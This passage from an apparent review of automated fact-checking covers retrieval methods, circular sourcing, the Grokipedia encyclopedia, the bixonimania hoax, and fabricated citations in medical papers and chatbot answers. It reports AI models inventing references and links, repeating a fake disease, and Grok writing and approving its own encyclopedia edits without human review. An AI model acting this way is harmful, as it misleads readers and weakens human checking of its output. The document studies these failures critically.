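| New prompt, Llama 3.1 405B | 8.7 | 71.1% |
| New prompt, Llama 3.1 8B after training | 8.1 | 71.8% |

Training made a small model as good at splitting claims as a model fifty times its size. The quality check was necessary. Without it, when the model was rewarded only for format and correct verdicts, it learned to split claims less, and its macro-F1 fell from 68.6% to 58.9% on a set of ChatGPT answers unlike its training data.

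The comparison doesn't include unsplit input, so it shows only that some ways of splitting work better than others. On those ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 56.4% with the trained splitter. In a similar set-up, Hu and colleagues measured 56.8% for MiniCheck with no splitting.

### Searching by words and by meaning

The pipeline then searches for documents about each sub-claim. Keyword search, usually with BM25, gives rare words more weight, so it is good at finding names and numbers. However, a search for "refused an Apple commercial" can miss a page with the words "Connery turned down an advert". Embedding search handles differences in wording better because it compares texts by lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Its typical error is to return passages that are on the right topic but contain no evidence about the claim.

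Many pipelines run both searches and combine the results. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores of the two searches and uses only each document's position in each list:

score(d) = Σ 1 ÷ (60 + rank of d in the list)

The sum runs over the lists in which document d appears. Here is an invented example for the Connery claim, with three documents:

| Document | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Sum | Score |
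|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retelling of the story | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 | 0.03227 |
| A debunking | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 | 0.03252 |
| A profile of Connery | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 | 0.03200 |

The debunking comes first because it ranked high in both searches. With the constant set to 60, first place in a list is worth only 3% more than third.

If each list holds 40 documents, this scoring ranks any document on both lists above any document on only one. A document that comes last in both scores 2/100, or 0.020, while one that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.016. A decisive page with unusual wording could therefore appear on only one list and rank below dozens of mediocre pages. To reduce this risk, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, add a second model that reads the claim alongside each candidate and reorders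 the candidates. At most eight passages then go to the judge.

### Searching once or searching again

A fixed search, like InFact's, runs its planned queries and stops, while in an adaptive search, like DEFAME's, an agent can search again after seeing the results. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The third shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search may well miss it.

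Several designs use the results of one search to choose the next. In the simplest, a model reads the passages, checks whether they are enough and, if not, names the missing fact. After the first two passages, for example, the next search can look for the country Alder is in. Another design writes up to three questions at the start, marks off the ones the results answer, and searches again for the rest. A stricter design uses each answer in the next query. It must find the name Mira in a source, with a quotation that the program checks, before it can search for where Mira was born. Searching again is risky because only eight passages reach the judge, and a new one can push out one that the judge needed.

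The evidence for adaptive search is mixed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tests an agent modelled on FIRE that could either give a verdict after one search or request a second. On AVeriTeC, it searched again for 16 of 63 claims, and accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% (six more correct verdicts). On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims, it searched again for 17 of 55, and accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4% (two fewer). The second search supplied eight passages instead of three, so some of the gain on AVeriTeC may come from reading more. Accuracy on both datasets was well below what the same model reached with evidence chosen by annotators.

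Pavlíček and colleagues audited each stage using a model with 9 billion parameters. They found that adaptive designs made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain. Earlier work they cite helps explain why. FIRE's developers noticed that small models tend to repeat nearly the same query and so retrieve nearly the same documents, and that forcing extra searches raised the cost without improving accuracy. Another group found that a search agent helped with political claims but not with claims from FEVER. Searching again probably helps when the first search has missed something and the agent can tell what it was.

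Better instructions may help agents search for evidence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives agents written guides based on the skills of human fact-checkers. The guides list query wordings to avoid, require a search for counter-evidence, and set out when to stop.

Another option is to train one small model to write the questions, search, answer and give the verdict, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) do in *From Verdict to Process*. The model earns a reward for a correct verdict, and also for questions and answers that resemble those of AVeriTeC's annotators. With both kinds of reward, Qwen3 8B reached 70.3% accuracy on AVeriTeC, compared with 64.2% with the verdict reward alone and 55.1% when the untrained model ran through InFact's fixed stages. HerO, the predecessor of HerO 2, reached 69.2% with the same model as its judge. The reward for questions and answers measures similarity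 of wording, so a shrewd question that no annotator thought of, such as what kind of website first published a story, would earn little.

### A database first, then the web

Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*, let an agent search both Wikidata and the web. Wikidata is a public *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as triplets such as "Paris, capital of, France". The agent, which runs on GPT-4o, looks up the people and things named in the claim, collects the facts connected to them, and keeps the most relevant. If these don't settle the claim, it can follow the connections one step further or search the web. It turns useful sentences from the web into triplets and adds them to the facts from Wikidata. Gong and colleagues also had the agent criticise its own attempts on 150 practice claims and used the criticism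 to improve its prompts.

Across seven datasets, the pipeline averaged 74.3% balanced accuracy, compared with 68.9% for FIRE. The real lead may be smaller, because Gong and colleagues report inconsistent scores for the complete pipeline on two datasets. On LIAR-New, a set of political claims, it scores 81.3% in their main comparison but 70.8% in the experiment where they removed parts to see what each contributed. On HOVER, the two scores are 72.8% and 69.8%. With the lower scores, the pipeline's average is 72.4%, and FIRE scores higher on LIAR-New.

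Wikidata helped mainly with claims drawn from Wikipedia. On FEVER, which is made up of such claims, web search alone scored 79.6% and the full pipeline scored 91.9%. On AVeriTeC's real-world claims, the scores were 72.4% and 73.2%. This is unsurprising, since Wikidata records capitals and birthplaces but is unlikely to have an entry on whether Sean Connery turned down a commercial.

### Poor, foreign and missing evidence

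A search can also succeed and return documents that are damaged, or in a language the model reads badly. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested both problems on two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. She took 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-check of it, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed every sentence that gave away the verdict. Two further tests used Greek and Romanian claims translated into English by machine. Accuracy with undamaged evidence was as follows:

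| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation recovered much of Llama's drop in score but rather less of Qwen's. No score after translation was as high as the same model's score on the English claims, although the English claims were different and may have been easier.

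Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways, each at two levels of severity. She deleted sentences at random, deleted the ones most relevant to the claim, replaced some with unrelated sentences, or changed details in the most relevant ones. Changing details lowered accuracy the most. At the milder level, Llama's accuracy in English fell from 80.0% to 55.8% when the most relevant sentences were deleted, and to 22.1% when their details were changed. At the more severe level, changing details lowered it to 16.8%.

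A model that answered "refuted" every time would have scored very well, because none of the claims was true and most were plainly false. Shah says she counted only the refuted claims, yet every percentage corresponds to a whole number of claims out of 190. Llama's German score amounts to 134 claims, when only 109 were refuted. The scores may instead be the share of claims that each model called refuted. The test with changed details also penalises a model for accepting its evidence, which is normally what a judge should do. Even so, the drop from English to Greek and Romanian is too large to dismiss for models of this size. The study did not test whether current large models have the same weakness.

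The wording of a claim also affects accuracy. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reworded claims without changing their factual content, and one search-based checker's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing at random between its two verdicts. Searching with several phrasings of each sub-claim, as Trinh and colleagues do, should make a pipeline less dependent on any one wording.

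Evidence about a new claim may not exist yet. In Akhter and colleagues' collection, which used news articles from within two days of each event, 31% of the rumours and 34% of the sub-claims remained unverified. Better queries can't retrieve evidence that doesn't exist, and source filters like RealTiCheck's only remove documents.

The rule for combining sub-claims should allow for such gaps but often doesn't. Trinh and colleagues' pipeline, like RealTiCheck, has no verdict for abstention, so one unreported part among ten is enough to make a claim "not supported". A better rule would return *refuted* if the evidence contradicts any part, *not enough evidence* if it contradicts none but leaves at least one open, and *supported* only if it confirms them all. Akhter and colleagues recommend marking the open parts as "unresolved" until there is enough evidence. A pipeline could also use these marks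 to decide what to search for the next day.

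## When several sources trace back to one

Circular sourcing, which journalists and intelligence officers call circular reporting, means mistaking copies of one source for independent confirmation. It is much older than AI. In the early 2000s, documents that came from Italy's military intelligence service seemed to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. They were forgeries, but other countries' agencies cited them, and each repetition made the story look better supported. A US intelligence official later told the Los Angeles Times that people hadn't realised it was "the same bad information coming in different doors".

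### Why three copies are worth one source

Bayes' rule shows how large the mistake can be. It can be written in terms of odds:

odds after a report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) ÷ P(report if the claim is false)

Suppose a claim has a 20% probability of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and a certain kind of source reports such a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, which raises the probability to 50%. If three such sources investigate independently and all report the claim, the odds rise to 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, and the probability is 16/17, or about 94%.

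Now suppose two of the three copied the third. They would have repeated its report whether it was true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1. The odds are 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the probability stays at 50%.

A checker often can't tell whether a later source copied the story or reported it independently. If each later source has an even chance of being a copy, it carries the story with probability 0.9 when the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.6 when the claim is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Each later source therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.5.

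| Pages carrying the story | All independent | Even chance that each later page is a copy | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 69% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 84% | 50% |

The gap widens as a story spreads, so the most popular rumours produce the most overconfident verdicts. Most pipelines don't do this calculation, but a threshold rule like RealTiCheck's overcounts copies in the same way.

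Whether sources are independent depends on who checked the story and has little to do with wording. A newspaper that repeats an agency report after phoning the ministry to check it adds some evidence, because it might have dropped the story if the ministry had disproved it. Likewise, if ten pages call the Connery letter a fake only because Snopes said so, they count as one debunking, even though they are right.

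### How a pipeline counts one source several times

The problem starts with the search. News agencies sell the same report to many newspapers, and other sites rewrite it, so a search for a popular story returns many copies. The Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles. It tested older models, including Grok-2 and a beta version of Grok-3, but newer tools may have the same problem, because a search engine that ranks pages by relevance won't necessarily rank an original above a good copy.

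The pipeline may then remove duplicates. The simplest method is to drop any page whose web address has already come up. This works when two queries find the same article, but it doesn't catch a news agency report republished on forty newspaper sites, because each copy has its own address.

Splitting the claim among agents can make the overlap even harder to see. One agent checks whether Apple wanted Connery for a commercial and finds JoBlo's article. Another checks whether he wrote to Jobs and finds a tweet of the letter. The judge receives two answers with different sources, but both sources trace back to Scoopertino. If the judge reads only summaries, they may omit a credit to Scoopertino at the bottom of a page.

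Finally, a checker's own verdict can come back to it as if it were independent evidence. Something similar happened to Alex Haley, the author of *Roots*. He told a group of Gambian experts his family's story about an ancestor named Kunta Kinte, and they looked for an oral historian who could confirm it. The man they found told Haley a very similar story, but it later emerged that he was essentially repeating what Haley had told the experts.

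A fact-checking pipeline can mistake its own verdict for an independent source if it publishes verdicts on the open web, or stores them, and later retrieves them as evidence. If each source multiplies the odds by 4, a checker that rated a claim at 50% and then counted its own verdict would move to 80% without any new evidence. The pipeline can easily block its own website, but it is much harder to block every page that has since quoted the verdict.

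### Grokipedia and the chatbots that cite it

The best-documented example of AI output returning as evidence involves chatbots with web search rather than fact-checking pipelines. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, as a rival to Wikipedia. It started with 885,279 articles, many labelled "Fact-checked by Grok".

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, examined nearly all of these articles within days of the launch. They found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that users had shared on X, and another 232 to Grok's own X account. Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one such conversation for a sentence about the aftermath of a food contamination scandal. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its answer by describing the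 dirt as "some solid, some speculative". The sentence in the article is unremarkable and probably true, but anyone who follows the citation finds only an earlier answer from the same model.

Such citations were rare. Triedman and Mantzarlis found over 40 million citations in Grokipedia, so about 3 in every 100,000 led to Grok. The count covers only the first week. The site has since grown to more than six million articles and seems to have had a mass rewrite in March 2026, so the number could be very different today.

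Grokipedia took far more from Wikipedia than its citations showed. A notice at the foot of 56% of its articles acknowledged that they were adapted from Wikipedia, but only 445 citations in the whole encyclopedia went to Wikipedia or its sister sites. Some articles copied Wikipedia without the notice. The entry on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's opening sentences, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) therefore treats Grokipedia as a generative layer built on top of Wikipedia. A checker that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may well have only one source for it.

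The parts that Grok added are even weaker. PolitiFact reviewed articles that departed from Wikipedia and found that the new text lacked references, cited sources that did not support it, or was misleading or opinionated. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles.

The evidence on academic sources is less clear. At launch, academic sites made up 19 of the 100 sites Grokipedia cited most, compared with two of Wikipedia's top 100. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found the reverse when it compared paired articles from the two encyclopedias. In a sample of 200 core topics added to the paper in September 2026, academic works made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's in 88% of the pairs. The most-cited sites are weak evidence of what a typical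 article cites, so the paired comparison is the better guide, at least for important topics.

In January 2026 the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, more than a dozen questions, and the model's answers cited Grokipedia nine times. According to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*, the questions covered topics such as political structures in Iran and the British historian Richard Evans. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* lists another topic, the Iranian government's ties to a telephone company. Gizmodo asked its own questions and got similar citations. OpenAI replied that the model "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources".

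A dozen questions chosen by reporters can show that something happens, but not how often. The Guardian also found that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia only on more obscure subjects, not on those where the site was known to mislead. This is still a concern, because an obscure subject has fewer other pages to contradict an error and fewer readers to notice it.

Ahrefs, which sells data on web searches, gave The Verge the much larger figures that appear in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Out of 13.6 million prompts, more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses referred to Grokipedia (about 2%), and 2.9 million referred to the English Wikipedia (about 21%). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* gives Ahrefs' counts of answers from other products that referred to Grokipedia: about 8,600 from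 Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot, 567 from Google's AI Overviews and two from Perplexity.

It also gives an estimate by Profound, another marketing firm, that Grokipedia made up 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. The two firms' figures are hard to reconcile. If each response has ten citations and 2% of responses cite Grokipedia once, Grokipedia would make up 0.2% of citations, at least ten times Profound's estimate. The firms may have used different prompts, and neither set is necessarily typical of what people ask.

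By March, Ahrefs counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia across AI products. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, points out that Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but 1,615 times as much traffic from search engines. Relative to search traffic, then, AI products cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

### What has changed since January 2026

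Citations of Grokipedia then seem to have fallen. Peec, which sells software for tracking how often chatbots mention a site, reports in *Google rankings affect AI visibility* that Grokipedia lost ground in Google's rankings in late January and early February 2026, and that ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products cited it less at the same time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* reports a further decline after Google changed its ranking system in March. Peec's explanation is that ChatGPT makes extensive use of Google Search. If so, five agents running on models from five companies may still be reading one search engine's results, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

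In February, CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that Grok had become the main author of suggested edits to Grokipedia as well as the one approving them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, looked at 34,519 pages and found 13,002 suggestions waiting and no decisions on any suggestion after late April. By August, the SpaceX article still didn't mention the company's 12 June stock market launch, though readers had asked for it to be added.

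Updates resumed in late September, but errors remain. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism, describes two Grokipedia articles about himself in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). One gives him 19 years in minor league baseball and a spell managing the Chicago White Sox, because Grok merged him with a baseball player of the same name. He counted 32 errors in the other, which is only about him. Both articles are labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

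These studies show each link from a Grok conversation through Grokipedia to a ChatGPT answer separately, but none follows a single false statement the whole way. Nor do they show a fact-checking pipeline reaching a wrong verdict because of Grokipedia. A pipeline that searches the open web, as DEFAME and *ClaimCheck* do, can retrieve the same pages as a chatbot, but one that uses AVeriTeC's fixed evidence pool can't, because the pool dates from 2023.

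### Counting origins

The direct remedy is to trace each statement to its origin. An agent would open a page, follow the source it cites, and repeat until it reaches a page that cites none. Pages that lead back to the same origin would then count as one source. Tracing the sentence about Verhofstadt takes one step.

Tracing sources back to a common origin fails when there is no record of where the text came from, as is the case for nearly everything that Grokipedia took from Wikipedia. An agent can instead look for the earliest version by date, but pages change after publication, and records of the changes may be wrong. DiResta and Robertson compared ten early edits to Grokipedia's article on the actress Prunella Scales with an archived log. The log listed all ten as approved, but the live site now lists nine as rejected, even though the article seems to include them.

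Other claims originate outside the web. Two newspapers that quote "a senior official" may have spoken to the same person, and no search will reveal it. An agent that does reach the origin has the separate problem of recognising satire or an invented disease like bixonimania. When tracing fails, a cautious pipeline could assume that the pages may be copies and use a low multiplier, as in the middle column of the table above. It would then abstain on some true claims that have several honest witnesses.

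A cheaper remedy is to group pages with similar text and count each group once. One method breaks each text into overlapping runs of words and measures how many the two texts share:

similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ runs found in either text

Comparing the three-word runs in two texts detects an agency report that forty newspapers printed unchanged, but misses a rewrite. "Connery refused an Apple commercial in a letter" and "In a letter Connery turned down Apple's advert" share one of their eleven distinct three-word runs, a similarity of 0.09.

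Embeddings work better on rewritten text because they compare meaning. Triedman and Mantzarlis cut each article into overlapping pieces and compared the two encyclopedias piece by piece. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the Wikipedia notice and 0.77 for the rest. But two reporters who independently describe the same fire will also produce texts with similar meanings, so a high score may only show that two pages share a subject. Law found an average similarity of 0.79 for matching articles in the two encyclopedias, against 0.62 for mismatched ones and 0.61 for other pages that rank for the same keywords. Those other pages could be shops or news stories, so a third encyclopedia written independently would be a better comparison. Without one, it is hard to know where to set the threshold. If it is too low, the pipeline treats independent sources as one, and if it is too high,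 the pipeline counts rewrites as separate sources.

Grouping creates another problem when copies differ in one important word. Triedman and Mantzarlis warn that similarity scores can miss small changes that alter the meaning. If the original includes "satirical" and a copy omits it, the two belong in one group, but the pipeline must keep the original for the judge.

Statistical copy detection looks for shared mistakes. Independent sources often agree on a fact because it is correct, but they rarely make the same error. Suppose two sources each get 10% of facts wrong, and each fact has 20 equally likely wrong answers. If the sources work independently, the chance that both give the same wrong answer is 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.0005. If one copies the other, the chance is 0.1, which is 200 times as high. A shared correct answer is only 1.11 times as likely under copying (0.9 compared with 0.81).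 With these invented numbers, one shared error is as strong a sign of copying as about fifty shared correct facts.

The misprint about the power station is one such sign. Similarly, any page that says the founder of PolitiFact hit 20 home runs in a season almost certainly got the claim from Grokipedia, directly or indirectly.

The method needs to know which statements are wrong, which is what the fact-checker is trying to find out. A program can estimate errors and copying together, starting from a guess and revising both, but if most of the pages are copies, it may treat their shared error as true. The method also needs many facts from each pair of sources, and a new rumour contains only one or two. Even when it works, it doesn't show who copied whom. AI writing makes it less reliable still, because a model that rewrites a page may correct the misprint that would have revealed the copying,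 and two sites that use the same model may produce the same error without either copying the other.

Source credibility scores are the easiest remedy to apply, since a pipeline only has to look up each website in a list. Wikipedia's editors keep a list covering 880 sites, and researchers have combined expert ratings into scores from 0 to 1. Triedman and Mantzarlis used both and found that neither covered most of the citations in either encyclopedia. Scoring whole sites is also crude, because everything on X gets the same score, whether it is an eyewitness's post or a conversation with Grok. And a pipeline that blocks Grokipedia will still accept an article in a respectable newspaper that relied on it.

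Credibility scores can make circular sourcing worse. Suppose a report in a well-rated newspaper multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 10 instead of 4. If three such papers print the same agency story, a pipeline that counts them separately raises the claim's probability from 20% to 99.6%. The single report behind them justifies raising it only to 71%.

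## How a weak source gains authority by being cited

Credibility scores also mislead in cases of citation laundering, where a respected source repeats a claim from a weak one. The score describes the newspaper or journal that repeated it, but the editors may never have checked the claim.

Citation laundering makes a weak source look more reliable than it is, unlike circular sourcing, which makes the number of sources look larger. Suppose a claim has a 20% probability of being true, and a blog post that deserves little trust multiplies its odds by 1.2, raising the probability to 23%. A medical journal then repeats the post without checking it. A pipeline that gives everything in the journal a multiplier of 10 would put the probability at 71% on the journal's article alone, and at 75% if it also counted the blog post as a second source. Nearly all of the error comes from trusting the journal's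 name, so a pipeline that removed duplicates and kept the journal as the better copy would still be at 71%.

### Four questions to ask of any citation

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does its text support the statement?
3. Is it first-hand, meaning that its author saw, measured or recorded the thing in question?
4. Is it independent of the other sources?

*From existence checking to semantic auditing* (2026) gives two purposes for a citation: to credit the people who did the work and to let readers verify what the text asserts. A fact-checker needs citations for verification, and each step of it takes more work than the last. Looking up a title or an address shows whether a source exists. The fact-checker then has to read the source to find out whether it supports the statement, and follow its references to find out where the statement came from.

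Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that citing a real source for something it does not support can do as much damage as citing an invented one, since both create false links between pieces of evidence. A good hoax can pass all four questions, because the hoaxer's document exists, contains the statement, presents itself as first-hand and relies on no other source.

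### An invented disease in a medical journal

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly gave people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. She told the podcast host Rachel Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention on the web into a full-blown disease.

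The name "bixonimania" first appeared in March 2024, in a blog post on Medium. Two papers followed on Preprints.org, where researchers post work before peer review, one in late April and the other on 6 May. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep", was presented as a randomised trial.

Osmanovic Thunström filled the papers with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser", and his university and its city don't exist. The title of the second paper includes the phrase "an r-BS design". The listed funders include a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the acknowledgements include colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. According to the methods section, the entire paper is made up.

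Chatbots repeated the story almost at once. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched it. Some questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she gave only symptoms, the chatbots suggested bixonimania after ruling out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies.

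She attributes the result mainly to the models' training data, much of which comes from the web. But the answers came within weeks of the first blog post, and models usually take months to go from data collection to release. The chatbots probably found the pages by searching the web, as a fact-checking pipeline does. A search for a newly invented word can return only the inventor's own pages.

The disease then entered the medical literature. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM), at a hospital in northern India. The peer-reviewed journal Cureus published the paper on 27 November 2024. A paragraph on screen time describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second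 preprint for this claim.

The sentence doesn't mention that its source is a preprint, and the measurements around it make its claim look better supported than it is. The study found that patients with severe melanosis averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. A hurried reader, or a model searching for evidence about blue light, could mistake bixonimania for one of the findings. But Banchhor and colleagues sorted their 250 patients into four types of melanosis, none of which was bixonimania, so their data provide no evidence for it.

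Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models more confident in the disease, because a peer-reviewed journal now named it. This is plausible, but chatbots had accepted the disease seven months before the journal did, and she doesn't compare their answers before and after the citation. The case clearly shows that an invented source can be cited in a respectable journal, but it is weaker evidence that the citation changed the chatbots' answers.

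Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after 16 months. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted after Nature contacted it while preparing a report on the experiment. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease" and says the editors have lost confidence in the paper's accuracy or provenance. It doesn't explain how the reference got into the paper. The authors disagree with the decision. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April, 23 months after posting it.

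In March 2026, ChatGPT first told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it treated the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". That is a fair defence against the answers of April 2024, which came from older models, but it doesn't explain the wrong answer of March 2026. Tangermann doesn't name the model behind either March answer. Because a chatbot's searches and wording vary between conversations, the same model could have given both, and a single question is a poor test of any model.

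A fair test of newer models needs another invented disease, because a search for "bixonimania" now brings up articles about the hoax.

Here is how the two papers fare on the four questions, as sources for the claim that bixonimania exists:

| Question | The Cureus paper | The second preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes, though now retracted | It did until April 2026 |
| Does its text support the claim? | Yes, in one sentence | The title does, but the methods section admits the invention |
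| Is it first-hand? | No, it cites the preprint | It presents itself as a trial, but there were no patients |
| Is it independent? | No | No, the blog posts and the other preprint share its creator |

### References to papers that nobody wrote

The bixonimania preprint was a real document, but medical journals also contain references to papers that do not exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues counted these references in a May 2026 research letter in The Lancet.

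The audit covered papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports totals of 2,471,758 papers and 125,615,773 references. The audit checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, a paper's number in the PubMed index. It left out the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026).

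CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that looked up each reference's identifier and compared the paper it found with the details in the reference. If they differed in more than formatting, the program searched four databases for the cited paper. A reference it couldn't find in any of them counted as fabricated. If the paper was real but had a different identifier, the reference counted as an error.

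This procedure found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. The rise over time is more worrying than the total. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose roughly tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 for papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026. The "12-fold" increase in the coverage matches the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

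The program's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may be real. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed, and it may have missed many. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could catch a reference to one only if the reference carried another paper's identifier.

Language models sometimes invent references or get their details wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) reports on 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 supplied for 70 recommendations in orthopaedics. The model made up 195 of them (7.1%) and got every detail right in only 49.3%. The most common error was a wrong PubMed identifier, which appeared in 37.3% of references. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may have lower error rates.

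The audit can't show that language models caused the rise. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have reached print. But companies that sell fraudulent papers and changes in which journals the archive includes could also have contributed.

According to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of Topaz's co-authors works, other articles have since cited some of these fabricated references, and some of the fakes appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care. In one article on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references that the program checked were fabricated, each fitted to the topic and credited to real urologists. When Topaz and colleagues did the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

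Fabricated references were also 57% more common in review articles than in other papers. A pipeline that ranks medical evidence by type would normally place a review above a single study, so a rule meant to select good sources favours the papers where fabricated references are more common.

### Links that lead nowhere

Chatbots and research agents usually cite web addresses, which are easier to test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers 53,090 links from ten models and agents that answered 100 research queries, and 168,021 links from three models that answered questions in 32 academic fields. The link counts listed for the ten models add up to only 23,269, so the 53,090 figure may include models left out of the analysis.

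A dead link can mean that the page has gone or that the model made up the address. Rao and colleagues separated the two in steps:

1. A program requests the page. If it gets an error or no connection, the link is dead. Refusals that usually mean a site is blocking programs don't count.
2. For each dead link, the program looks in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is merely out of date. If it has none, the link counts as invented.

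For the ten models, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links counted as invented. The table shows five of them.

| Model or agent | Links | Invented | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

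These rates may not be lower bounds, as Rao and colleagues call them, because the archive is missing some real pages. Those pages are counted as invented, which raises the rates. It is impossible to tell from these data whether this raises the rates more than other errors lower them.

Out-of-date links are in one way a good sign, because they suggest that the model got the address from a real search index. None of GPT-4o's dead links had archived copies, as one would expect if it had generated the addresses itself.

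A deep research agent searches many times and writes a long report. Together, the two in the study invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent raised that average because it supplied almost three-quarters of the pair's links, while OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary search models. The fairest comparison is of Gemini 2.5 Pro with itself, and it invented links at nearly three times the rate as a deep research agent than with ordinary search. At 113 links per report, Google's agent would invent about 15 in each.

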